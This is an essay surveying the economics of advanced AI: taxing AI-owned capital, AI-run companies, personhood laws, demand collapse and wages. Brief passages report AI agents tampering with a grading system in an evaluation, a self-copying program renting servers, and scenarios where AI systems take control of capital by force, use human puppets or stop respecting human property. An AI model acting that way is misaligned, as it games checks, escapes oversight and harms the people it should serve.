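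| 900% | 54 | 46 |

No real government could go that far. People evade high taxes, and they do more for themselves. For example, a consumption tax makes running a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing up by hand nearly free. A more realistic figure is 37.5 per cent, the rate at which a consumption tax could replace all current taxes in the United States. Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return to capital if the government can't raise the consumption tax far enough. They also favour heavy taxes on the rent from land and other fixed factors, since taxing these doesn't reduce their supply.

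*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a consumption tax on the tokens that language models process. The tax would add a percentage to the price of AI services wherever people use them, so countries without AI companies of their own would also get revenue. Businesses would be exempt, because taxing what they use in production would distort how they produce. Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to raise little in the long run. They argue that once AI can do every task, software will be abundant, and most income will go to the owners of the chips and robots that run it.

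Another problem with the business exemption is that an AI that bought tokens to run and enlarge itself would look like a business and pay no tax. Irwin and colleagues leave out the stage when this would matter, because they think it occurs only in the most extreme forecasts.

### Taxing an AI that spends for itself

Korinek and Lockwood describe several ways an economy could reach that stage. A few people might own the AI industry and be so rich that they reinvest nearly everything it earns, or AI systems might gather resources for their own purposes. In either case, a consumption tax can only move goods from one person to another. If people consume 5 units in an economy that makes 100, a consumption tax can't raise their total above 5.

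In Korinek and Lockwood's model of this economy, one AI entity owns all the capital, K. Output is AK, where A is a constant, and includes both what the capital produces during the year and the capital left at the end of it. The AI spends part of the output on its own aims. The government takes a share τ of the remainder and gives it to people, who have no other income. The rest becomes next year's capital.

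The AI has logarithmic preferences, so 1 per cent more spending is worth the same to it however much it already spends. Having 1 per cent more capital next year allows 1 per cent more spending in every year from then on. With a discount factor of γ, that is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), times as much as 1 per cent more spending now. The AI therefore does best by dividing output between spending and saving in the ratio 1 to γ/(1 − γ), so it spends a share 1 − γ. The tax doesn't affect this choice, because it shrinks next year's capital by the same percentage whatever the AI saves.

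That leaves γAK for the government to tax. People receive τγAK, and capital grows by a factor of (1 − τ)γA each year. People's preferences take the same form, with discount factor β, so the tax rate affects their lifetime satisfaction only through

ln τ / (1 − β) + β · ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from taking a larger share every year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. Their sum is highest when τ = 1 − β, so the best rate depends on how patient people are, not on the AI's aims or productivity. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree.

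Suppose K = 100, A = 1.25 and γ = β = 0.96. Output is 125, the AI spends 5, and 120 remains. The best tax, 4 per cent, gives people 4.8 units and leaves capital of 115.2 for the next year. A 20 per cent tax gives people 24 units at once but leaves only 96. Repeating this every year gives people the following amounts:

| Tax rate | First year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 6.7 | 211 |
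| 4% | 4.8 | 19.8 | 335 |
| 11% | 13.2 | 25.5 | 95 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 16.0 | 7 |

Any rate above 16.7 per cent shrinks the capital stock. The 1 per cent tax gives people more than the 4 per cent tax only after 45 years, which at this discount factor is too late to make up for giving them less in the early decades.

The 4 per cent tax gives people about a fifth of the year's net output, because it applies to the whole capital stock and not just to the year's profit. Of the 125 units, 100 only replace the capital the AI started with. The other 25 are net output, of which the AI spends 5, people get 4.8 and 15.2 become new capital. Korinek and Lockwood think corporate income tax could be the starting point for such a tax, since companies are already non-human taxpayers. However, it currently lets firms deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts most of the normal return.

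The AI's patience doesn't change the best tax rate, but it greatly affects how much people receive. If γ were 0.99, the AI would spend only 1.25 units in the first year, and after 30 years the same 4 per cent tax would give people about 869 units instead of 335.

The 4 per cent result depends on the logarithm. Korinek and Lockwood also give a general formula:

τ = 1 − β^σ · (γA)^(σ−1)

Here σ measures how willing people are to postpone consumption, and σ = 1 is the logarithmic case. With σ = 0.5, which they consider more realistic, the best rate in the example rises to about 11 per cent. People know that growth will make them much richer, so they would rather have more of the gain now.

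The government could tax any part of the AI's income that is rent at a higher rate. Korinek and Lockwood think it could take nearly all of that rent without reducing the AI's investment. In Korinek's example economy, where machines displace people by acquiring land, giving people all the rent that machines collect would have the same effect as returning the land to them.

### Objections to the harvesting model

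In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a commentary on an earlier draft, Matthew Weinzierl (2025) finds the proposed taxes less radical than they sound. Most rich countries already tax consumption, and most countries tax dividends, capital gains and profits, regardless of what theorists advise. Weinzierl thinks they do so partly because such taxes make the political and economic system seem legitimate, which would matter even more if the owners of AI became enormously rich. Weinzierl also thinks discouraging some investment would hardly matter in a world of abundance.

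In the model, a high tax such as 20 per cent is harmful mainly because people consume the capital that would have produced their later income. The tax does not discourage saving, because the AI saves the same share of its output at any tax rate.

Weinzierl worries more than Korinek and Lockwood about people who lose their work. Their tax model gives everyone the same payment, but Weinzierl doubts that a large basic income would help societies adjust. Weinzierl would rather subsidise work, including tasks that pay little today but mean a lot to those who do them. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that supports such subsidies only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to take a job, such as structure in their daily lives or a more stable society. The disagreement is therefore about the size of those benefits, which the tax model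 can't determine.

Taxing AI is a familiar problem if people still control it. In his most serious objection, Weinzierl asks why an AI that people don't control would "allow" the tax. Korinek and Lockwood's model doesn't address this objection, because its AI always pays in full.

The model also keeps the tax rate constant. In the logarithmic case people lose nothing by this, since 4 per cent is the best rate every year. With σ = 0.5, the best rate depends on how productive capital is, and would rise from 11 to 18 per cent if γA rose from 1.2 to 1.44. A constant rate would also be a mistake if the first years' revenue didn't cover what people needed to subsist. If they needed 6 units a year in the example, a 4 per cent tax would raise too little at first. The government could instead take 6 units in each of the first two years, after which 4 per cent would be enough.

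The model has a single AI owner, so it leaves out the possibility that one AI entity outgrows the others. If several entities paid the same tax, one with γ = 0.99 would grow about 3 per cent faster each year than one with γ = 0.96, and the ratio of their sizes would increase more than 20-fold over a century. People would gain from the faster-growing entity's saving, but their income would increasingly depend on one taxpayer. The model also has only one government. Growiec and colleagues warn that capital moves abroad easily, so countries that taxed it heavily would need to coordinate.

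### A human economy beside an AI economy

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, AI owns everything from the start. Growiec and colleagues describe how AI might come to own capital while people keep theirs. Companies could let AI systems manage their own earnings because competitors were doing so, or the systems could take control by force. The systems might act as legal persons, sign for a parent company, use human "puppets" or operate illegally. As long as they respected human property, people and AI would both accumulate capital, which Growiec and colleagues call a dual economy.

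They expect the human share of capital in such an economy to shrink towards zero, even though nobody takes anything from people. Suppose people start with 100 units of capital, which grow by 3 per cent a year. AI starts with 1 unit, which grows by 15.2 per cent a year, as in the taxed economy above:

| Year | Human-owned capital | AI-owned capital | Human share | Yearly revenue from the 4% tax on AI |
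|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% | 0.05 |
| 30 | 243 | 70 | 78% | 3.3 |
| 60 | 589 | 4,866 | 11% | 234 |
| 90 | 1,430 | 339,414 | 0.4% | 16,292 |

In year 90, people own 14 times as much as they did at the start, and the tax brings them more in a year than all their capital is worth. So a shrinking share doesn't have to make people poorer. But the growth rates are based on the assumption that the two economies don't need the same scarce inputs. Growiec and colleagues expect that the two might compete for energy, land or minerals, and that a sufficiently capable AI might then stop respecting human property. They exclude that case from their analysis of policy.

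Inequality among people might fall in a dual economy, because the human part would grow slowly and still use human work. To spread the gains while people still own most capital, Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal share of the income from capital. The payments rise automatically as the capital stock grows, whereas a government has to keep raising a basic income. The researchers add that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again.

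### Companies that people own and AI runs

Taxing an AI requires knowing which resources it controls, which is hard because software can copy itself, split up or disappear within seconds. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new type of company to solve this problem, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name.

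A public registry would list each A-corp's human owners and the digital keys that prove an action is the company's. The AI that held the main key could give limited powers to others. For example, it might let one copy of itself read messages but not spend money, and let another spend up to 100 dollars. Anyone dealing with these copies could check their powers in the registry within a fraction of a second. The law would attribute every action taken with a valid key to the company, however many AI systems were involved.

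Arbel and colleagues expect this to give each company consistent aims, even if nobody can tell what its AI systems' goals are. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it has reason to share the main key only with systems that share its goals. If it gives the key to systems with other goals, they will spend the company's money on their own projects until the company can't pay for computing power. Fines would work on the surviving companies because they would leave the AI systems with less money to spend.

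The human owners could take the profits or close the company at any time. Arbel and colleagues think the owners might still choose to pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own aims. This salary would be like the 5 units that the AI keeps in Korinek and Lockwood's example, but small and voluntary.

Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that A-corps could slowly take over the economy. They argue that the profits from automation will go to someone, and that without A-corps they might go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money, and voters could limit their size or bar them from critical industries. A registry showing the tax office which companies AI systems run, and who owns those companies, would make this easier. The reply assumes that voters keep their power while AI systems run more and more of the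 economy.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank sees a flaw in limited liability for AI entities. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), they cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split their business among many that hold very little capital. A company with 100 units of capital that causes 50 units of harm can pay in full. If its owner had split it into 100 companies with 1 unit each, the one responsible could pay only 1, and the victims would bear the other 49. Many of the entities would also run on the same AI model, so a single defect could make all of them cause harm at once, and pooling the risk would not help.

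Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each company to discourage splitting. They also point out that courts can hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital. But the costs would deter splitting only if they were large compared with the liability it avoids, and Zucca finds that minimum capital requirements for each entity lose their effectiveness.

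### What the law allows now

No current law appears to let an AI system own property in its own name, and several American states have acted to rule it out. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or contain related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which calls such laws premature. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

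In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Delaware AIC* that a Delaware proposal would instead give an AI agent its own legal entity in a pilot program that regulators supervise. The entity could sign contracts, own property and be sued. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting personhood to advanced AI would be unjustified and disastrous, and recommend that natural persons stay in control.

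An AI may not need personhood to control property. Tennessee has a law against AI personhood, but both it and Wyoming already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which can make decisions through an algorithm instead of human managers. The legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, argue that software could also run more ordinary legal entities. A ban on personhood restricts who can legally own property, but what matters in Korinek and Lockwood's model is who decides how the income from it is spent.

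### When people and AI would trade

People might need less help from taxes if they could earn a living by trading with AI. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, describe an economy in which people and AI might not trade at all. The total amount of money is fixed, and each agent, human or AI, repeatedly divides its money between buying from others and producing for itself. It keeps the money it assigns to its own production. Agents care about their average satisfaction over the long run, so it matters to them whether the money they spend comes back.

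Suppose one person and one AI spend all their money on each other. On average, each holds half of it. If the person stopped buying from the AI, the AI would keep spending until the person held all the money. Trade can therefore last only if a dollar spent on the AI gives the person at least twice as much satisfaction as a dollar spent at home. If the AI's goods are only 1.5 times as good, the person gets 0.75 (half of 1.5) from trading and 1 from refusing. The same condition applies to the AI. Even when both conditions hold, the two may remain without trade, because neither gains by being the only one to buy.

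Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. In every equilibrium, the AI agents trade only with each other or with themselves, and so do the people. An AI never has a reason to buy from a person, so any money that people spend on AI never returns to them. People therefore stop buying from AI and gain nothing from its abilities.

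This result depends on the assumption that prices never change. In an ordinary market, people who couldn't find buyers would lower their prices until a dollar bought more from them than from an AI. The result also depends on people not owning land or energy that the AI agents need and can't get from each other.

A tax would weaken the result even with fixed prices, because it would return money to people. For example, the government might move 4 per cent of the AI agents' money to people each round. People would then hold one twenty-sixth of all the money if they spent everything they had on AI, and would eventually hold all of it if they bought nothing from AI. People acting together would gain from trade if a dollar spent on AI gave them more than 26 times the satisfaction of a dollar spent among themselves. A tax of 20 per cent would lower that threshold to six times.

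## Whether an economy needs human buyers

Most firms sell to people, or to other firms that do, and most people pay with their wages. Martin Ford, a writer on automation, concluded in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that an economy built on mass-market production "must ultimately go into decline" once machines do most jobs, because the workers who lose their wages are also the customers. The economist Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes Ford and illustrates his argument with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and output rises. When machines take over the groves too, nobody earns a wage. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items daily, although its machines could produce 10,000.

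### A spiral of layoffs and lost sales

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is set in the United States. The investment research firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction, and writes it as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their peak. Companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The workers find lower-paid jobs (one goes from 180,000 dollars a year as a product manager to 45,000 as a driver) and spend less. Firms that sell to them lose revenue, buy more AI to cut costs, and lay off more people.

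A typical company in the scenario used to spend 100 million dollars a year on staff and 5 million on AI. Now it spends 70 million on staff and 20 million on AI. The workers have lost 30 million, of which 15 million goes to AI suppliers and 15 million becomes profit, if the company's sales don't fall. Total demand falls only if the suppliers and shareholders spend less of the 30 million than the workers would have.

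CitriniResearch expects households to spend much less. It uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods a country makes, but never circulates through the economy. Taken literally, this can't last, because output is counted when somebody buys it or when it joins a firm's unsold stock, and firms whose unsold stock keeps growing soon produce less. The scenario does include one large group of other buyers, the big cloud companies, which go on investing 150 to 200 billion dollars a quarter. FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)*, a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts US household consumption at an annual rate of 22.3 trillion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all the cloud companies' investment were new spending in the United States, it would make up for a fall of only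 about 3 per cent in that consumption.

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days that the essay showed ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The scenario does give little weight to falling prices. If AI does $100 worth of work for $20, competing firms will charge less, and whatever income people still have will buy more.

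### Why firms would not hold back

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why competition would prevent executives from keeping workers in order to keep customers, even if they saw the spiral coming. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but all the firms in the market share the loss of that worker's spending. With N equal firms, each bears only 1/N of the sales lost through its own layoffs.

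Suppose seven firms pay each worker 100, and AI can do the same job for 30, so replacing a worker saves 70. Laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their income from new jobs or benefits. They would have spent half of the income they lost on these firms' products, so each layoff reduces the firms' total sales by 35. The firm that lays off the worker loses 5 of that, and its six rivals together lose the other 30.

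If the extra cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to 100 for the hardest, a firm will automate jobs until this cost reaches the net gain from automating a job. A firm that counts only its own lost sales has a net gain of 70 − 5 = 65, so it automates 65 per cent of its jobs. If the firms could decide together, they would count all the lost sales, which would reduce the net gain to 70 − 35 = 35, and they would automate only 35 per cent.

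| | Jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| No firm automates | 0% | 0 |
| The firms decide together | 35% | 6.1 |
| Each firm decides alone | 65% | 1.6 |

Owners lose most of the possible gain, and workers lose more jobs than they would if the firms acted together. Knowing this doesn't change what firms do, and a promise to automate less would not be credible, because automating 65 per cent is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. A basic income would raise every firm's sales but would not change this choice. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that rivals lose when it is automated (30 in the example), would reduce automation to 35 per cent.

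The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't establish that demand must fall across the whole economy. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and neither do the suppliers who receive 30 for each AI that replaces a worker. That money leaves the industry, but the owners and suppliers still have it. Automating a job saves owners 70 and removes 35 of spending on the industry's products. If owners spent half of their savings on those products, they would replace the lost spending. The firms would still automate 61 per cent of jobs, more than would maximize their joint profit, but lost wages would no longer shrink their market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. But by the same reasoning, what owners and AI suppliers spend in other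 industries should be counted too.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that if the trap were operating, profits would fall during mass layoffs, whereas cheaper technology normally raises profits. They accept that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to show this. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, reports in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that total US corporate profits rose by 206 billion dollars in the third quarter, after rising by 384 billion in the second.

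### How output could fall from 100 to 52

Imas works out how large a collapse in demand could be. In the model, firms produce only what they can sell. Workers spend 90 per cent of each extra unit of income, owners spend 20 per cent, and there is also some baseline spending, B, that doesn't depend on current income. With s for the labour share, output is

Y = B + [0.9 · s + 0.2 · (1 − s)] · Y

Before AI, the labour share is 0.60, so the bracket is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. With baseline spending B at 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 0.05 and prices by 30 per cent. Lower prices raise B only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. The bracket falls to 0.045 + 0.19 = 0.235, and output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52. The economy could produce far more than before, but about half of its old output no longer has a buyer.

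The small rise in baseline spending matters a great deal. The same equation gives the labour share below which output would drop under 100:

| Baseline spending after AI | Output falls if the labour share is below |
|---|---|
| 38 | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 80 | Never |

If cheaper goods led people to double their baseline spending, even the collapse to a 5 per cent labour share would hardly matter. Imas defends the small rise with the history of lighting, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, while nobody began using 40,000 times as much light. A reader of the essay replies that use per person did rise about 13,000-fold. If so, spending on light fell only by about two-thirds after an almost unimaginable drop in price, which is weak support for satiation. Besides, people with enough light can buy something else. (Baseline spending has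 a problem of its own. Workers with almost no wages could keep it up only from savings, loans or benefits.)

The result also depends on an assumption about the money owners don't spend. Normally they lend it, interest rates fall, and other people borrow it to build things. Imas's first model leaves investment out. A second version includes it but sets a lower limit on interest rates, as there is when savers can hold cash instead of accepting a rate well below zero. Suppose that before AI the 100 units of output consist of 23 units of baseline consumption, 62 of consumption out of income, and 15 of investment. When the labour share falls to 5 per cent, consumption out of income drops to 23.5. Investment would then have to rise from 15 to 53.5 to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that, and firms keep investing 15 per cent of what they sell, output falls to about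 37.

Imas doubts that output will shrink. For that to happen, the labour share would have to fall a long way, although the table shows that a modest fall is enough if people are satiated. People keep finding new things to want. In the past these included air conditioning and foreign travel, and in future they may include longer lives. The prospect of selling such things gives owners a reason to invest. Governments would probably also act before a depression set in, for example by creating a public investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend. Imas expects weaker demand to slow the growth from AI but not reverse it.

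American data for 2026 suggest no shortage of spending. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker notes that the interest rate on ten-year government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in a year. Many observers blame borrowing for AI, though Baker is not sure they are right. Whatever the cause, rates are well above any floor. Baker also attributes the growth in consumption, 3.8 per cent at an annual rate, to rising share prices, so shareholders with AI gains are apparently still spending.

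### When low wages reduce saving

Seth Benzell and colleagues described a different way for automation to shrink an economy in *Robots Are Us* (2015). In Imas's summary of their model, everyone works when young and lives on savings when old. Some people write software, and others provide personal services that machines can't. When software starts to last longer, programmers earn more at first because their work stays useful. Later they compete with the code that earlier programmers left behind, and their wages fall. Many move into services, where wages fall too.

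When young people earn lower wages, they save less, and their savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. With less capital, wages fall further. In one simulation by Benzell and colleagues, where people save little, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then settles 4.2 per cent below its starting point. The capital stock ends 65 per cent smaller and wages 25 per cent lower. When they raise the saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

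In Imas's demand model people save too much, while in *Robots Are Us* they save too little. Nothing goes unsold in *Robots Are Us*, so more customers would not help. The remedy in Imas's model is to move income to people who will spend it, while in *Robots Are Us* it is to move income to people who will save it. Imas suggests that giving everyone a share of capital that they can't sell could serve both purposes.

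An AI that owned capital and reinvested its earnings would also end the shortage of saving, but it would not raise anyone's pension. The mechanism in *Robots Are Us* would stop working at Edhan and Hellman's breakaway point, after which investment no longer depends on workers' savings.

### Buyers that are not households

Nothing in Imas's equation requires the buyers to be people, or the purchases to be consumer goods. After AI arrives, 5 of every 100 units of income go to workers and 95 to whoever owns everything else. If m is the share of those 95 units that the recipients spend, output stays at 100 when

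100 = 40 + 0.9 × 5 + m × 95

which gives m ≈ 0.58. At the old rate of 20 per cent they would spend 19 units, so they need to spend another 36.5. Data centres would do as well as yachts.

| Share of non-labour income spent | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 70 | 3.5 |
| 58% | 100 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 138 | 6.9 |

Korinek's framework implies that an economy does not need human buyers, and its extreme case is an economy without them. Rich people already spend in ways that have little to do with consumption. Jeff Bezos has put billions of dollars from Amazon into Blue Origin, a rocket company, and the engineers and steelmakers who supply it are as busy as they would be if he had spent the money on cars. An AI with the goal of curing cancer or building a larger computer would also need suppliers.

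When a population grows, through immigration for example, the economy gains both workers and customers, so output and sales rise together. AI systems that earned and spent money would have the same effect, and faster, because new systems don't need 20 years to mature.

War economies come closest to a historical test. According to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, household consumption fell from 72 per cent of American GDP in 1939 to about 53 per cent in 1942, while factories ran at full capacity to make ships and weapons. In 1932, deep in the Depression, the share had been 82 per cent, because investment had fallen even further than consumption. The consumption share alone therefore doesn't show whether demand is strong or an economy is healthy. But the buyer in 1942 was a government that could tax and borrow, so the case shows only that a large buyer can replace households if it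 has the money and wants the goods.

Machine purchases are an unreliable source of demand because most investors buy machines to make a profit, as when they build data centres to sell computing later. If every listed company announced that it would put all its money into rockets with no hope of a return, lenders and shareholders would take heavy losses and stop supplying funds. Investment for profit can keep demand up for years, but investors will stop if the customers they expect never appear. Those customers can be other expanding firms, as long as each new machine earns enough to justify the next. Spending on a project that somebody wants for itself doesn't depend on later sales. Whether an economy can do without human buyers therefore depends on who controls the income from machines and what they want. The more of that income goes to founders with grand projects, or to AI systems that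 seek to grow, the weaker Ford's argument becomes.

### What people receive when output holds up

In the third row of the table, output is back at 100, but wages have fallen to 5 from 60 before AI. Ford's opponents could therefore be right that production will continue, even if workers lose nearly all their wages. Imas similarly argues that official statistics could show growth while a large part of the population loses its main source of income.

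For people without property, the case with plenty of machine demand may be the more dangerous one. In the economy that has shrunk to 52, machines stand idle, and a transfer from owners to workers puts them back to work. If owners give workers 10 units, workers spend 9 of them and owners cut their own spending by 2. Once this extra 7 units of demand has worked through the economy, output has risen by about 9, and owners have got back 8.7 units in additional income. The transfer has cost them 1.3. (No single owner would volunteer, because most of the extra sales would go to others, as they do among Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's firms.)

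If spending on machines and projects already keeps the economy working at capacity, the same transfer costs the owners 10, because any food or electricity that goes to workers has to be taken from another use. Owners who need customers have a selfish reason to support a basic income, but they lose that reason once machines can replace customers as well as workers.

### Measuring who absorbs output

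In a 2019 lecture, Korinek tried to measure how spending is split between people and machines, using US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018. Household consumption, which Korinek labelled "human absorption", was 68 per cent of GDP. Investment, labelled "machine absorption", was 18 per cent, and government purchases, labelled "shared", were 17 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because the US imported more than it exported.

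The table below compares Korinek's figures with those for the second quarter of 2026. Consumption comes from FRED, investment from FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment (GPDI)*, and GDP from Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a copy of the official series. The last row is the rest of GDP. The 2026 shares are approximate because the investment figure predates a revision of the accounts.

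| Trillions of dollars a year | Q2 2018 | Share | Q2 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 13.9 | 68% | 22.0 | 68% |
| Private investment | 3.6 | 18% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Government purchases, less the trade deficit | 2.9 | 14% | 4.9 | 15% |
| GDP | 20.4 | | 32.6 | |

The split has hardly changed over eight years that include the largest AI investment boom so far. By this measure, the share of American output going to machines is not yet growing.

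Within the total, though, investment has shifted heavily towards AI. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Software investment grew by 9.6 per cent and research and development by 7.5 per cent, while housing investment fell by 3.3 per cent, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Baker finds that AI accounts for almost all the growth in investment, and that spending on business buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025.

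Accountants classify investment by type of asset, such as computers, software and buildings, so the accounts have no line for AI, but they do allow a rough range. Private investment was running 359 billion dollars a year higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase equal to 1.1 per cent of GDP. If Baker is right about the source of the growth, AI investment must be at least that large. It can't be more than about 13 per cent of GDP, the total for private investment excluding households and non-profit institutions. Part of the increase reflects higher prices, since Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment were rising at a rate of 13 per cent a year. Many of the chips come from abroad, so American machines are also using the output of other countries.

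Most investment only replaces capital that wears out or becomes obsolete. FRED's *Net domestic investment*, which subtracts this replacement, puts private net investment at 1.25 trillion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, or about 4 per cent of GDP. In Korinek's terms, nearly four-fifths of what machines and buildings absorbed went to maintenance and a fifth to growth. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, gross investment rose by about 275 billion dollars, but net investment rose by about 43 billion. One likely reason is that chips become obsolete much sooner than buildings.

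### What Korinek's table misclassifies

A new house counts as investment, so Korinek's table classes it as machine absorption, although a family will live in it. FRED's *Gross private domestic investment* series for households and institutions consists largely of housing and came to 1.3 trillion dollars at the end of 2025. Counting it as human absorption would raise that share to about 72 per cent of GDP and lower machine absorption to about 13 per cent. It would also make the recent shift easier to see, because the table currently does not change when a builder switches from houses to data centres, even though output has moved from people to machines.

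On the same slide, Korinek points out an error in the other direction, which is probably larger. Most of what AI systems use is a running cost for some company, so it counts as an intermediate purchase. The company in CitriniResearch's scenario raises its AI budget from 5 million dollars to 20 million without recording any investment of its own. If a household pays 100 dollars for an AI service and the provider spends 60 of them on electricity and rented computing, the accounts show 100 dollars of human consumption.

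Adding the 60 dollars to machine absorption would count them twice. Splitting the 100 dollars into 60 for machines and 40 for people would also be misleading, since the machines used the electricity to do something the household wanted. Only running costs that serve no person belong on the machine side, and the accounts don't separate these from other running costs.

The law can also change what counts as final output when nothing physical changes. Suppose a farm in a country that allows slavery has a harvest worth 100, and the owner feeds 40 of it to enslaved workers. If accountants treat this food like fuel for a tractor, final output is 60. After emancipation, the workers earn wages of 40 and buy the same food, and final output is 100. Accountants treat an AI's electricity like the food before emancipation. If AI systems began to run themselves for their own purposes, GDP could fall while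 the physical economy grew, because a rising share of output would be counted as fuel.

### Purchases by AI agents

The accounts have no separate entry for spending on an AI agent's own aims. If an agent rented one server for its employer and a second for itself, accountants would record both as the employer's business costs.

Known examples of such spending are tiny. In the 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, agents used computing power to tamper with the grading system without being asked, and OpenAI bore the cost. The program that rents servers with Bitcoin and copies itself onto them makes real purchases, but people designed it to do so. CitriniResearch imagines shopping agents that run all day without waiting for requests, with the typical American using 400,000 tokens a day in March 2027. Even those agents mostly look for lower prices for their users.

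The trillions spent on buildings, equipment and software still depend on people who expect a return. Baker warns that the economy is vulnerable to a collapse of the AI bubble. Such a collapse is possible only because lenders and shareholders can stop paying. If data-centre construction continued after they opposed it, that would be a reason to suspect that the spending served some other aim, but not proof, because a founder with a majority of the votes could also keep building. Investigators would have to find out whether any person could still cancel the orders.

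## Whether people can be priced out of resources and work

An economy can keep producing and selling as much as ever even when most people can no longer earn a living from their work. That would not necessarily make them poor. In Korinek's example economy, once machines do four times a person's work, wages cover a quarter of what people need and land rent covers the rest. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) similarly think that, in reality, full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but that most people will be much better off because wages are not their only income. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs.

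People with property can therefore live well even if wages fall below the cost of living. Suppose two people each need 1 unit of income a year, half of it for land and energy. One earns 1 unit in wages. The other earns no wages but owns enough land and energy for their own needs and receives half a unit in dividends to cover the rest. If land and energy triple in price, the wage earner needs 2 units and can pay for only half, while the owner lives as before. Many people are closer to the wage earner's position, since a small minority owns most shares.

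### How the cost of machines limits wages

Suppose investors can add as many machines as they like at a yearly cost of sm each, including upkeep, wear and interest. A machine does Am units of work and a person does Ah. If a unit of work sells for p, a machine earns p·Am. As long as that is more than sm, investors gain by building another machine, and the extra work pushes p down. They stop when p·Am = sm, which means p = sm/Am. A person sells work at the same price, so

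highest wage = sm · Ah / Am

If a machine costs 1,000 a year and does ten times a person's work, nobody will pay a person more than 100.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) imagines a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in six weeks. If the robot lasted three years, and power, repairs and interest doubled its cost, an hour of its work would cost about $2.30. Once such robots were plentiful, a person who did the same work could not charge more than that.

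The limit also holds when there are many kinds of work. Suppose a machine costs 1 dollar an hour and can write 100 pages or cook 20 meals in that time, while a person can write 1 page or cook 2 meals. Competition brings the price of a page down to 1 cent and the price of a meal to 5 cents, so the person can earn 1 cent an hour by writing or 10 cents by cooking. The person has a comparative advantage in cooking, where they are least far behind the machine. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, and it determines which job pays them best, but that job may still pay very little, as it does here.

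In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people enough to live on once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. Some economists expect comparative advantage to protect workers, but the principle shows only that both sides gain from trade, not that people gain enough to eat.

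### Whether scarce computing power protects jobs

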